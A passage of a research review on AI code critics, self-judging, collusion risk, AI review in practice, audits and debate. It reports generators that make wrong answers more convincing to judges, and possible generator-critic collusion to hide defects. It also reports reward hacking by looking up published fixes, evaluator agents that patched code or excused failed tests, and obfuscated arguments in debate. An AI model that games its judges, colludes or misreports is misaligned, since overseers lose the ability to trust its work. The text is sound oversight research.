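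A simple classifier trained for the purpose could separate GPT-5's stripped programs from other models' at least 93 per cent of the time, so the code did contain evidence of which model wrote it. The models didn't use that evidence when asked. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the five models were small or fast, the programs averaged 7 to 20 lines, and earlier work on text found that fine-tuning greatly improves self-recognition.

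### One model as generator and judge

Self-play, in which a model trains on its own verdicts, is the extreme case of sharing. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions. The model judged its answers without seeing the solutions, then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

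Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without first writing out its reasoning. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, the pass rate can exceed $a$ by at most $1 - a$, so a weak generator has much more room to mislead its judge. When the models could reason first, they were right 76 to 88 per cent of the time, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.13. The dramatic figure therefore applies to work near the limit of a model's ability. Even there, the effect did not always occur. When Google's Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge, the pass rate rose while accuracy did not in three of five runs.

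Zhou scored the answers with a frozen copy of the original judge to test whether the pass rate had risen because the judge had become more lenient. The frozen copy's false approval rate still rose from 65 to 89 per cent, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the judge's pass rate did not rise faster than accuracy.

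These errors also got past models that had no part in the training, so shared weights can't be the main reason they were approved. A Llama judge's false approval rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent and a Gemma judge's from 76 to 92. A panel that approved only when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all agreed still passed 55 per cent of wrong answers in one run and 65 per cent on average.

The judge was able to detect these errors, but it followed the generator's answer instead of checking it. Zhou calls this a shared blind spot, yet the same Qwen model solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked on them alone and could reason. Telling the judge to recompute the answer still left the false approval rate at 72 per cent. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even with the generator's answer still in view.

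A judge that works independently can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

$$\text{false approval rate} \leq 1 - \text{judge's own accuracy}$$

This remedy was less effective for code. In an experiment without any training, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for 120 recent competition problems and checked them with hidden tests. Qwen3-1.7B approved 45 per cent of its own wrong programs, Gemma-3-12B approved 60 per cent of them and Qwen3-8B approved 26 per cent. All three approved the same 16 per cent, compared with the roughly 7 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The exact ratio is uncertain because each of the three runs had only about 70 wrong programs.

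Zhou then applied best-of-$n$ selection, with 16 programs per problem. With Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge, the gap between the judge's approval and the test results grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the programs barely improved. When the judge wrote its own solution first, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. Here the judges do seem to lack some of the ability they need, and changing the procedure can't supply it.

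### What the reward pays the critic to do

Training in Zhou's experiment never rewarded a separate critic, so it did not reinforce silence about flaws. When the critic is trained, the choice of reward determines whether silence is reinforced. Suppose a reviewer approves a flawed function 80 per cent of the time if the critic says nothing and 10 per cent if it reports the flaw. The generator receives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

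| Critic's reward | Critic's average if silent | If it reports | Pair's total if silent | If it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the generator's | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 minus the generator's | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If training rewards both the generator and the critic when a reviewer approves the code, it also rewards both when the code is approved because the critic didn't report a defect. No team would choose this reward deliberately, but a team that tuned both models on records of which pull requests were merged would come close to it.

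If the critic earns 1 minus the generator's reward $R$, their rewards always add up to 1, so no agreement between them, such as the critic staying silent about a defect, can leave both better off. However, the critic also earns more when it persuades the reviewer to reject sound code. The reward doesn't remove a blind spot that the two share, although it rewards improvements in the critic's search for flaws.

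*ExecuCritic* pays the critic for being right, whichever way the verdict goes. The critic learns to predict whether a program will pass its tests, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure. The generator writes eight programs per problem, and training adjusts it according to

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

Here $A_i$ measures how program $i$ did on the tests compared with the other seven, $S_i$ measures how its critic score compares with theirs, and $\alpha$ sets the critic's weight. The factor $\rho$ is the correlation between the critic's ranking of the eight programs and their ranking by test results. If the two rankings are uncorrelated, $\rho$ is zero and the critic's score has no effect.

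The average score on six coding benchmarks was 48.3 per cent, compared with 44.9 for similar training without a critic. When Cao and He trusted the critic fully by fixing $\rho$ at 1, the score was 46.0. They saw no reward hacking, and think the tests probably prevented it. But tests only protect against the defects they check for. If no test swaps a file after the code checks it and before the code opens it, this critic receives the full reward for approving code with a race condition.

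#### Why the constant total is not a guarantee

Constant-sum rewards work through trial and error. Training samples several critiques of the same flawed function, and those that report the flaw get a higher reward, so the critic becomes more likely to report flaws. The critic doesn't need to understand the game or want to win. The same process works even if one set of weights plays both roles, provided that training scores each role separately.

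Training can reinforce the critic's reporting of flaws only if the critic reports some to begin with. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this limit in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their account of work at Google DeepMind. They expect debate training to begin with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and they say that it "locally precludes collusion" from there. They write that models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge.

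Although the generator's and critic's points always add up to the same total, models with aims outside the game might both prefer an outcome that the points don't measure, such as getting their code into use. They could also compete honestly during training and cooperate later, when they are no longer being scored.

### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

The researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers can easily prevent collusion, even among AI systems far more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement, lists the conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, a scheme that survives if one of them defects, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated decisions that the others can observe, and common knowledge of these conditions. The opposite conditions make collusion fragile, and Drexler considers them quite natural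 to implement. Developers already want several competing proposals and varied critics because these produce better answers.

A generator and a critic built from the same base model do badly on this list. There are only two of them, they have nearly the same training history, and they may interact over thousands of pull requests. The generator can even pass messages to the critic in code comments. One point in their favour is that a scheme to hide defects fails if the critic reports a single serious flaw. Adding an unrelated critic that never sees the first one's comments would help with several items on the list.

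Opponents replied that very capable systems will find a way to cooperate if they all gain by it. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict what the others would do. Drexler answered that he claimed only that some workable arrangement exists, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. That is a fair reply to anyone who says collusion is inevitable, but it helps less when a developer has to choose an arrangement and can't test it on systems that don't exist yet.

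Another objection was that language models learn from much the same text, so it is hard to keep them ignorant of one another's circumstances. Copies of a model may also have no reason to betray each other, and may give matching answers without any agreement. Drexler thinks a designer should often count copies as a single source of information. One commenter accepted the argument for large, carefully designed groups but thought that two extremely capable models in an open contest would probably collude. A single generator with a single critic is much closer to that contest than to Drexler's groups.

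### Remedies and what they cost

Lu and colleagues' results suggest choosing a critic from another family, but a large gap in ability matters more than family. In Zhou's code experiment, Gemma-3-12B approved more than twice as many of the wrong programs as Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B came from the generator's family. Using another company's model can also mean sending that company private code. A team should therefore compare candidate critics on its own generator's errors rather than assume the least related one is best.

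Adding more critics brings quickly diminishing returns. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. Training against a panel can also weaken the protection it offers. When Zhou rewarded answers only if judges from three model families all approved, the panel's false approval rate rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the rate for a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

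Giving the critic separate weights does not by itself make it independent, since two copies of one checkpoint have already learned most of the same things. It also uses more memory and may reduce performance. When Cao and He stopped using the shared frozen model, the average benchmark score fell from 48.3 to 46.9 per cent, and the share of real GitHub issues resolved from 18.3 to 16.7 per cent. They measured code quality but not how many of the generator's flaws the critic missed, so the separate critic may still have shared fewer blind spots with the generator.

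Checks from outside the pair avoid the problem of similarity, but each has its own limits. Tests leave gaps, as they did for the file function. Having a judge solve the problem first works only if the judge can solve it, and because two correct programs seldom match word for word, comparing the judge's solution with the generator's requires running both. Expert review is expensive, but a team doesn't need it for every change. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and the mistakes that judges share. For code review, experts could regularly examine a random sample of the current generator's code without seeing the critic's comments, then count how many of their findings the critic missed.

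## What AI code review in daily use shows

OpenAI's code reviewer is an extreme case of shared training, because the same model writes the code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues trained the reviewer as part of the models behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. Such tools are now routine, and Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

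### How OpenAI built its reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their AI reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. Teams can set their own balance between missed bugs and false alarms in an instruction file that they keep with the code.

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer that can run the file function, for instance, can pass it "/safedir-old/keys.txt" and see whether the file opens.

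Further training made the comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant, judging by engineers' ratings of reviews on popular open-source projects. OpenAI has said little about the data or reward used in this training. In a November 2025 talk, Maja Trębacz said the training aimed at issues someone would want fixed and had to treat human-written and AI-written code alike.

Even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. More than once, Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. Over 80 per cent of developers' reactions to the reviewer are positive, but a developer can click a thumbs-up in a second, so these reactions are weak evidence about difficult comments.

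### How often authors act on its comments

Authors change their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments, which is high for an AI tool. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60 per cent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 per cent of comments from AI reviewers, though the two sources may count addressed comments differently.

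The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex wrote on its own. People act on 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on code written by its own model. The figures are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. The lower rate could mean that comments on Codex's code are wrong more often, or that people who delegate a task care less about fixing the result. The other 64 per cent of Codex's pull requests received no comment and may contain flaws that the reviewer missed.

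Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on issues that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the compute that the generator had used, it found a large share of the serious issues. But it found fewer in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. That could be because Codex had already removed the flaws it could easily recognise, or because it was writing different kinds of code. The test could not include issues that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed.

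### Whether the reviewer's verdicts train the generator

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it uses the reviewer's verdicts to train the generator. Trębacz and colleagues describe the checks used in training as a separate design that can use extra information about each task, which suggests that the deployed reviewer does not supply the reward. In the talk, however, Trębacz said that deployment offers "extra training signals" for recursive reward modelling, a method in which trained models help people evaluate other models. She also warned that the generator might learn to write code that evades the reviewer.

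The generator and reviewer share a model, so if OpenAI trains the reviewer on developers' reactions, it also changes the weights that write the code, even if it never rewards the generator based on the reviewer's verdicts.

The Qwen Team has disclosed more about how it uses feedback from daily work. For *The Verification Horizon*, it collected 125,528 sessions between the company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each reply from an engineer. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the replies were neutral, 20 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. Training pushed the generator away from work that drew negative replies and towards work that drew positive ones, and taught it to imitate work that drew neutral replies.

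The resulting model solved 59.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, compared with 54.2 per cent for a model that imitated everything equally. The feedback helped, but an engineer who overlooks a flaw has no reason to object to it, so the flawed code gets a neutral or positive label.

### Defects found after merging

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of a company shifting code review to AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written. The share with an automated review had risen from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share with any human review had fallen from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with at least one review comment written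 by a person had fallen from about 39 to 21 per cent.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

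The decline in human review is consistent with a risk Trębacz described, that developers treat a clean AI review as proof that code is safe. She said OpenAI had begun to see such reliance, though it was not yet a prominent problem. Some developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also worried that they had relied on AI review and not read the change closely enough themselves.

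Comparisons between AI-written and human-written code give different results depending on the measure. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job*, traced fixes to pull requests that coding agents had written for popular open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days of merging, 4.5 per cent needed a confirmed fix. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests in the same repositories and period. Codex had the highest rate of the five agents, at 5.5 per cent. Yet *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, over 90 days, developers reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and those of another agent, Devin, at about 1.3 times the human rate.

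At Meta, a system called RADAR can approve low-risk code changes before any person has reviewed them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes reviewed by RADAR were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and led to production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR first screens out changes that a separate model rates as risky, and its AI reviewer approves only those it rates as safe with high confidence, such as formatting or the removal of unused code. The figures therefore show that Meta can identify safe changes, but provide much less evidence about whether its AI reviewer would catch a subtle flaw in a risky one.

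Acceptance rates are even harder to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects merged 45.2 per cent of agent-written pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4 per cent of those reviewed only by humans. They blame noisy AI comments, but maintainers may also leave a pull request to AI reviewers because they don't want it. Merged code isn't necessarily good either. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (*Beyond Bug Fixes*, 2026) ran an automatic code analyser on merged fixes by AI agents and found that some had introduced severe new bugs.

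### Reviewers from the same family and from others

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found no sign that AI reviewers leave fewer comments on code from their own product, as they might if they were lenient towards it. The study covered 248,641 agent-written pull requests with AI reviews. GitHub's Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed a similar difference, and Codex showed almost none.

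This is weak evidence against leniency. The two groups of pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and a minority of them, with very many comments, accounted for most of the gap. Different products can also run the same model. Above all, nobody knows how many flaws the pull requests contained.

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models from different families, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, write programs for 116 competition problems, then review and correct their own and each other's programs without running them. Review by the other model helped only when the reviewer was the stronger programmer. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed hidden tests from 71.6 to 89.7 per cent, while GPT-5.5's review of its own programs raised it to 84.5. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's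 programs and broke 13, which lowered their pass rate from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent. Claude's review of its own programs left their pass rate unchanged.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, tested AI reviewers on 150 planted errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from pairing different models.

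### What the records leave out

A bug fix or revert enters these records only after someone notices a problem. Code with a race condition that an attacker discovers two years later counts as sound in a 30-day or 90-day study. OpenAI's observation that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes has the same weakness.

The share of comments that authors act on measures whether the reviewer is useful, not whether the approved code is safe. A reviewer that points out ten small mistakes and misses a serious vulnerability scores 100 per cent if the author corrects all ten. Merge speed is no better a measure of safety. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that a fast merge may mean that the reviewer was confident or that the review was superficial.

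Trends in the number of comments are also ambiguous. In this invented example, the critic raises no false alarms. It comments on 24 per cent of changes at first, but on only 12 per cent after further training of the generator. The fall could have two very different explanations.

| | Changes with a flaw | Share of flaws the critic catches | Changes with a comment | Changes with a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
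| Before | 30% | 80% | 24% | 6% |
| After, if the code improved | 15% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| After, if the flaws became harder to see | 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% |

To reduce cheating during reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team used a monitor that checked the log of each attempt at a coding task and penalised shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. Without the penalty, 28.57 per cent of attempts across three benchmarks passed the tests and also triggered the monitor; with it, 0.56 per cent did. However, the same monitor was used for both the penalty and the measurement, so a passing attempt counted as honest if the monitor missed its shortcut.

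Some of the improvement is probably real. The total pass rate, including attempts that triggered the monitor, was lower with the penalty (61.1 per cent) than without it (68.8 per cent). A generator that had merely hidden its shortcuts would have kept the passes they earned. The team also had an AI agent search new attempts for unfamiliar shortcuts and added what it found to the monitor's list. The team concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves.

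### A delayed audit

To tell whether code has improved or its flaws are just better hidden, a team has to examine changes that nobody complained about. It could draw a random sample of all approved changes and have experts review them some weeks after merging, so that bug reports and incidents have time to arrive. The experts should run the code on hostile inputs, not just read it. They should not see the critic's comments at first, and ideally they should not know whether a person or a model wrote each change.

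In the invented example, suppose authors fix every flaw the critic reports and reviewers then approve all the changes. Before the extra training, auditors checking 200 approved changes would find about 12 flawed ones. Afterwards they would find about 6 if the code had improved, or about 36 if the flaws had become harder to see. Smaller shifts require larger audits. To reliably distinguish a flaw rate of 4 per cent from one of 6 per cent, a team would need to audit about 1,900 changes in each period. At 50 minutes per change, roughly the time contractors spent on each example in the CriticGPT tests, that would take nearly 1,600 hours per period.

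Experts miss flaws as well. Two experts can estimate how many flaws a sample contains by reviewing it separately. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$, and together they have found 25. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same kinds of flaw. Using AI agents as auditors would cost less, but the Qwen Team found that its evaluator agents sometimes repaired the generator's code before testing it, or made excuses for failed tests.

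For each flaw, the team should also record what happened in the original review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested AI reviewers on wrong patches. They raised no concern in 106 reviews, but in another 163 they named a specific functional concern and passed the patch anyway. If the critic raised a concern, a team can address the failure by changing how it uses the critic's comments, but if the critic raised none, the team needs a better critic or a different check. Auditing human-written changes the same way would provide a baseline, and repeating the audit for each new version of the generator would show whether the flaw rate changes with training.

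Some companies already do parts of this. OpenAI describes how Datadog, a software monitoring company, reconstructed old pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran Codex's reviewer on them. This tests the reviewer on flaws that people missed, but only those that later contributed to incidents. Meta has a person review some human-written changes after they merge, but it waives this review for the changes that seem safest, which a random sample would also have to include.

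At least part of the audit has to stay out of the generator's training. If the audit's results were used as a reward, training would start to favour flaws that the auditors miss.

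## Debate as a remedy: the theory

An audit can reveal hidden flaws, but it doesn't change the training reward. Debate changes it by rewarding two models for persuading a judge, one by defending an answer and the other by attacking it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this game as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### The game

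In the original version of debate, two models each answer the same question, and their answers may match. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. For code review, it is simpler to have the generator submit and defend a program while the critic argues that it is wrong. In either version, developers can drop the exchange after training and use only the opening answer.

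Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate over a pull request might go. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The generator traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library called there behaves differently. The generator cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production servers run another version. The judge now only has to check a version number, without having to understand the whole pull request.

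A critic like CriticGPT comments once and is trained to write comments that raters prefer. In debate, the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the program, so it has more reason to search for flaws. Because the two models' rewards add up to a fixed total, they can't both gain by keeping quiet about a flaw. The generator can also reply, so the critic may lose the debate if it raises a false alarm. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's first answer improves. Rebuttals may matter less when debate is only used to judge finished answers. In that setting, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rebuttals made no measurable difference.

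### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. This judge can decide harder problems as the models take more turns.

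| Turns before the verdict | What the judge sees | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question | P: the judge can solve them alone |
| 1 | An answer | NP: the judge can check a solution |
| 2 | An answer and a critique | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Any polynomial number | A full debate | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Ordinary training on approval corresponds to one turn, and review with a single critique to two. In a full debate about a question $q$, the generator can force a win if

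$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, the generator has an opening statement $x_0$ that lets it answer whatever the critic replies, round after round, until the judge accepts. The board game Go works the same way. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

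The theorem assumes optimal play, in which each model makes the best possible statement, however much computation it takes to find. It also assumes that the judge applies $H$ without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the models and the training method, rather than the judge, may limit what developers can train.

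### Finding one faulty line in 1,024

Suppose the generator has written a 1,024-line program that produces invoices, and one line is wrong. To avoid having the judge read it all, the generator states what should be true halfway through, for instance that after line 512 the variable `subtotal` holds the price of all items with discounts applied. It now has to defend two smaller claims, that lines 1 to 512 compute this subtotal correctly and that lines 513 to 1,024 turn a correct subtotal into a correct invoice. Since the program is wrong, at least one of these claims is false, and the critic names it.

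Suppose the critic picks the first half. The generator then states what should be true after line 256, and the critic picks lines 257 to 512. Eight more choices, each halving the range, narrow the dispute to line 389. Ten choices are enough to reduce 1,024 lines to one, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Line 389 applies a discount if `quantity > 100`, but the specification says that discounts start at 100 items. The judge compares this one line with one sentence of the specification and rejects the program. If the critic had picked a sound half at any step, the debate would have ended on a sound line and the generator would have won.

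A program with loops can execute far more steps than it has lines. The models can repeatedly halve the program's run instead of its text, and 30 choices are enough to narrow a billion steps to one. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for checking a long simulation.

The judge has little to read even if the generator writes out every intermediate result at the start and the critic points straight to the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that for a circuit of $s$ logic gates, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate. For 1,024 gates that is 13 bits, ten to identify the disputed gate and three for its claimed output and two inputs. For a million gates it is about 23. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the error.

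### Flaws that halving misses

The file function's race condition lies between two correct lines, one that checks the path and one that opens the file. If the generator's claim about the program's midpoint is only that the path led inside "/safedir" when checked, both halves meet their specifications. The critic then has to dispute the claim that two correct halves make a correct program. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano allow for this by adding a question to each round about whether the statements support the answer.

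The generator could also change a term's meaning, so that `price` includes tax in one half and excludes it in the other. Barnes and Christiano propose cross-examination as a remedy. The critic questions a saved copy of the generator that does not know which part of the program the debate has moved on to. The critic can then show the judge any inconsistent answers.

Halving also fails if the specification doesn't settle the disputed point. If it says only that "large orders" get a discount, the judge has nothing to compare line 389 with. Many of the defective functions that all of Dong's auditors missed seemed to have specifications with this problem. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a model that admits a question can't be settled and successfully defends that position. However, debate would be useless if a model could win every time by claiming that the question can't be settled.

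Other problems appear only after months. Code can pass every test and still be so tangled that each new feature takes twice as long to build. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give maintainability as an example of a goal that tests don't capture. The critic can predict trouble and the generator can deny it, but the judge has no way yet to check who is right. Breaking the forecast into steps may not help. Irving and colleagues point out that when events depend on chance, a dishonest model can describe a chain of events in which each step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely.

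An experienced engineer may rightly expect such trouble without being able to prove it. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debate can fail to expose even a single-line flaw if the critic cannot locate it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often construct an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know contains an error that neither can find.

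Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest generator claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above $X$. The tests let the critic conclude that at least one of these statements is false, but a critic that could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. The critic can therefore only guess, and must guess again each time the generator splits a range in two.

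The judge can't believe a critic just because the critic is sure there is an error somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the two cases look nearly identical to the judge because almost every step in the false argument is also correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments small enough that a random search would find an error, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

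A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, a wrong answer will rest on several false sub-claims, and the debater may not know which ones are false.

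Code can end up in the same state without any dishonesty. Suppose the generator writes 1,024 lines that coordinate many simultaneous processes. Both models are almost certain from experience that code like this contains a race condition, but neither can locate it. If a known input made the program fail, the critic could find the fault by inspecting the program's state at successive halfway points. Without such an input, it has to guess which half contains the fault each time. Even if the fault is in a single line, thechance of guessing right all ten times is 1 in 1,024. The generator therefore almost always wins and receives the reward for flawed code. When neither model can locate a flaw, this form of debate is no better than ordinary training on approval.

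### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the generator write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The critic reads all the steps and points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the RSA example, a dishonest model could no longer rely on two broad claims, because it would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

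The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest model and the judge. For a computation of $T$ steps, the honest model needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on $T$.

That guarantee assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. In a version that drops this assumption, the generator also predicts how people will answer. Suppose it is reviewing a medical study and predicts that three quarters of raters will see a clear flaw. If the critic objects, the judge asks raters. The judge rejects the generator's answer if the share who see the flaw is too far from the prediction. The number of judgements grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. This version saves work only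 if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some questions.

The main limitation is that a complete, checkable argument has to exist and be short enough to write. For a pull request, the generator would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. That gives up the main advantage of the halving method, which requires explaining only the disputed part.

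### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The generator, called the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims, and the critic, called the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The generator then picks a sub-claim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last one. The generator's reward depends on how far off the critic's estimate was, and the generator loses points if it named the wrong direction.

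Suppose a program has four modules and both models know that exactly one is faulty, but not which. In ordinary debate, the critic has to pick a module, and the generator wins three times out of four. In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives each module a 75 per cent chance of being sound, and the program as a whole no chance. If the generator picks a module and says that 75 per cent is too low, it gains 0.25 when the module is sound and loses 0.75 when it is not. Its average gain is

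$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0$$

so it gains nothing by hiding an error that it can't locate either.

The critic can't defeat sound code just by doubting everything. If it gives a module a 40 per cent chance of being sound, but its later estimates for the module's parts imply 90 per cent, the generator is rewarded for having said that 40 was too low. These rewards increase from round to round, so the generator can make up for its earlier losses by exposing the critic's inconsistency late in the debate.

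An honest generator is sure to come out ahead only if two conditions hold. It has to know the correct answer to every sub-claim that might come up, and its argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each sub-claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\epsilon$$

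and a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. If a program works only when all of its $q$ parts are correct, a single error is enough to break it, and $\rho$ is $q$, the largest value possible.

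This makes ordinary code a hard case. With $d$ rounds, training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before the results provide a useful signal. For a program split in half ten times, $\rho$ is 2 and $\rho^d$ is 1,024, so the method takes no less work than checking every line. The earlier example needed only ten choices because the critic knew which half was wrong each time.

If every available argument is unstable, the method rejects the generator's answer even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Their guarantee against false arguments does not need stability, but it holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also allows the critic more computing power than the generator. The amount grows more than eightfold with each sub-claim added to a split, so splits have to be small. An earlier version of the paper defined stability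 incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

#### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. The generator splits its claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. The critic then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the generator claims that two thirds of 99 papers support its conclusion when most do not, a random pick among the papers it cites as support has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a false claim. If it claims that only 50 of the 99 do, a single false claim would change the result, so the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive.

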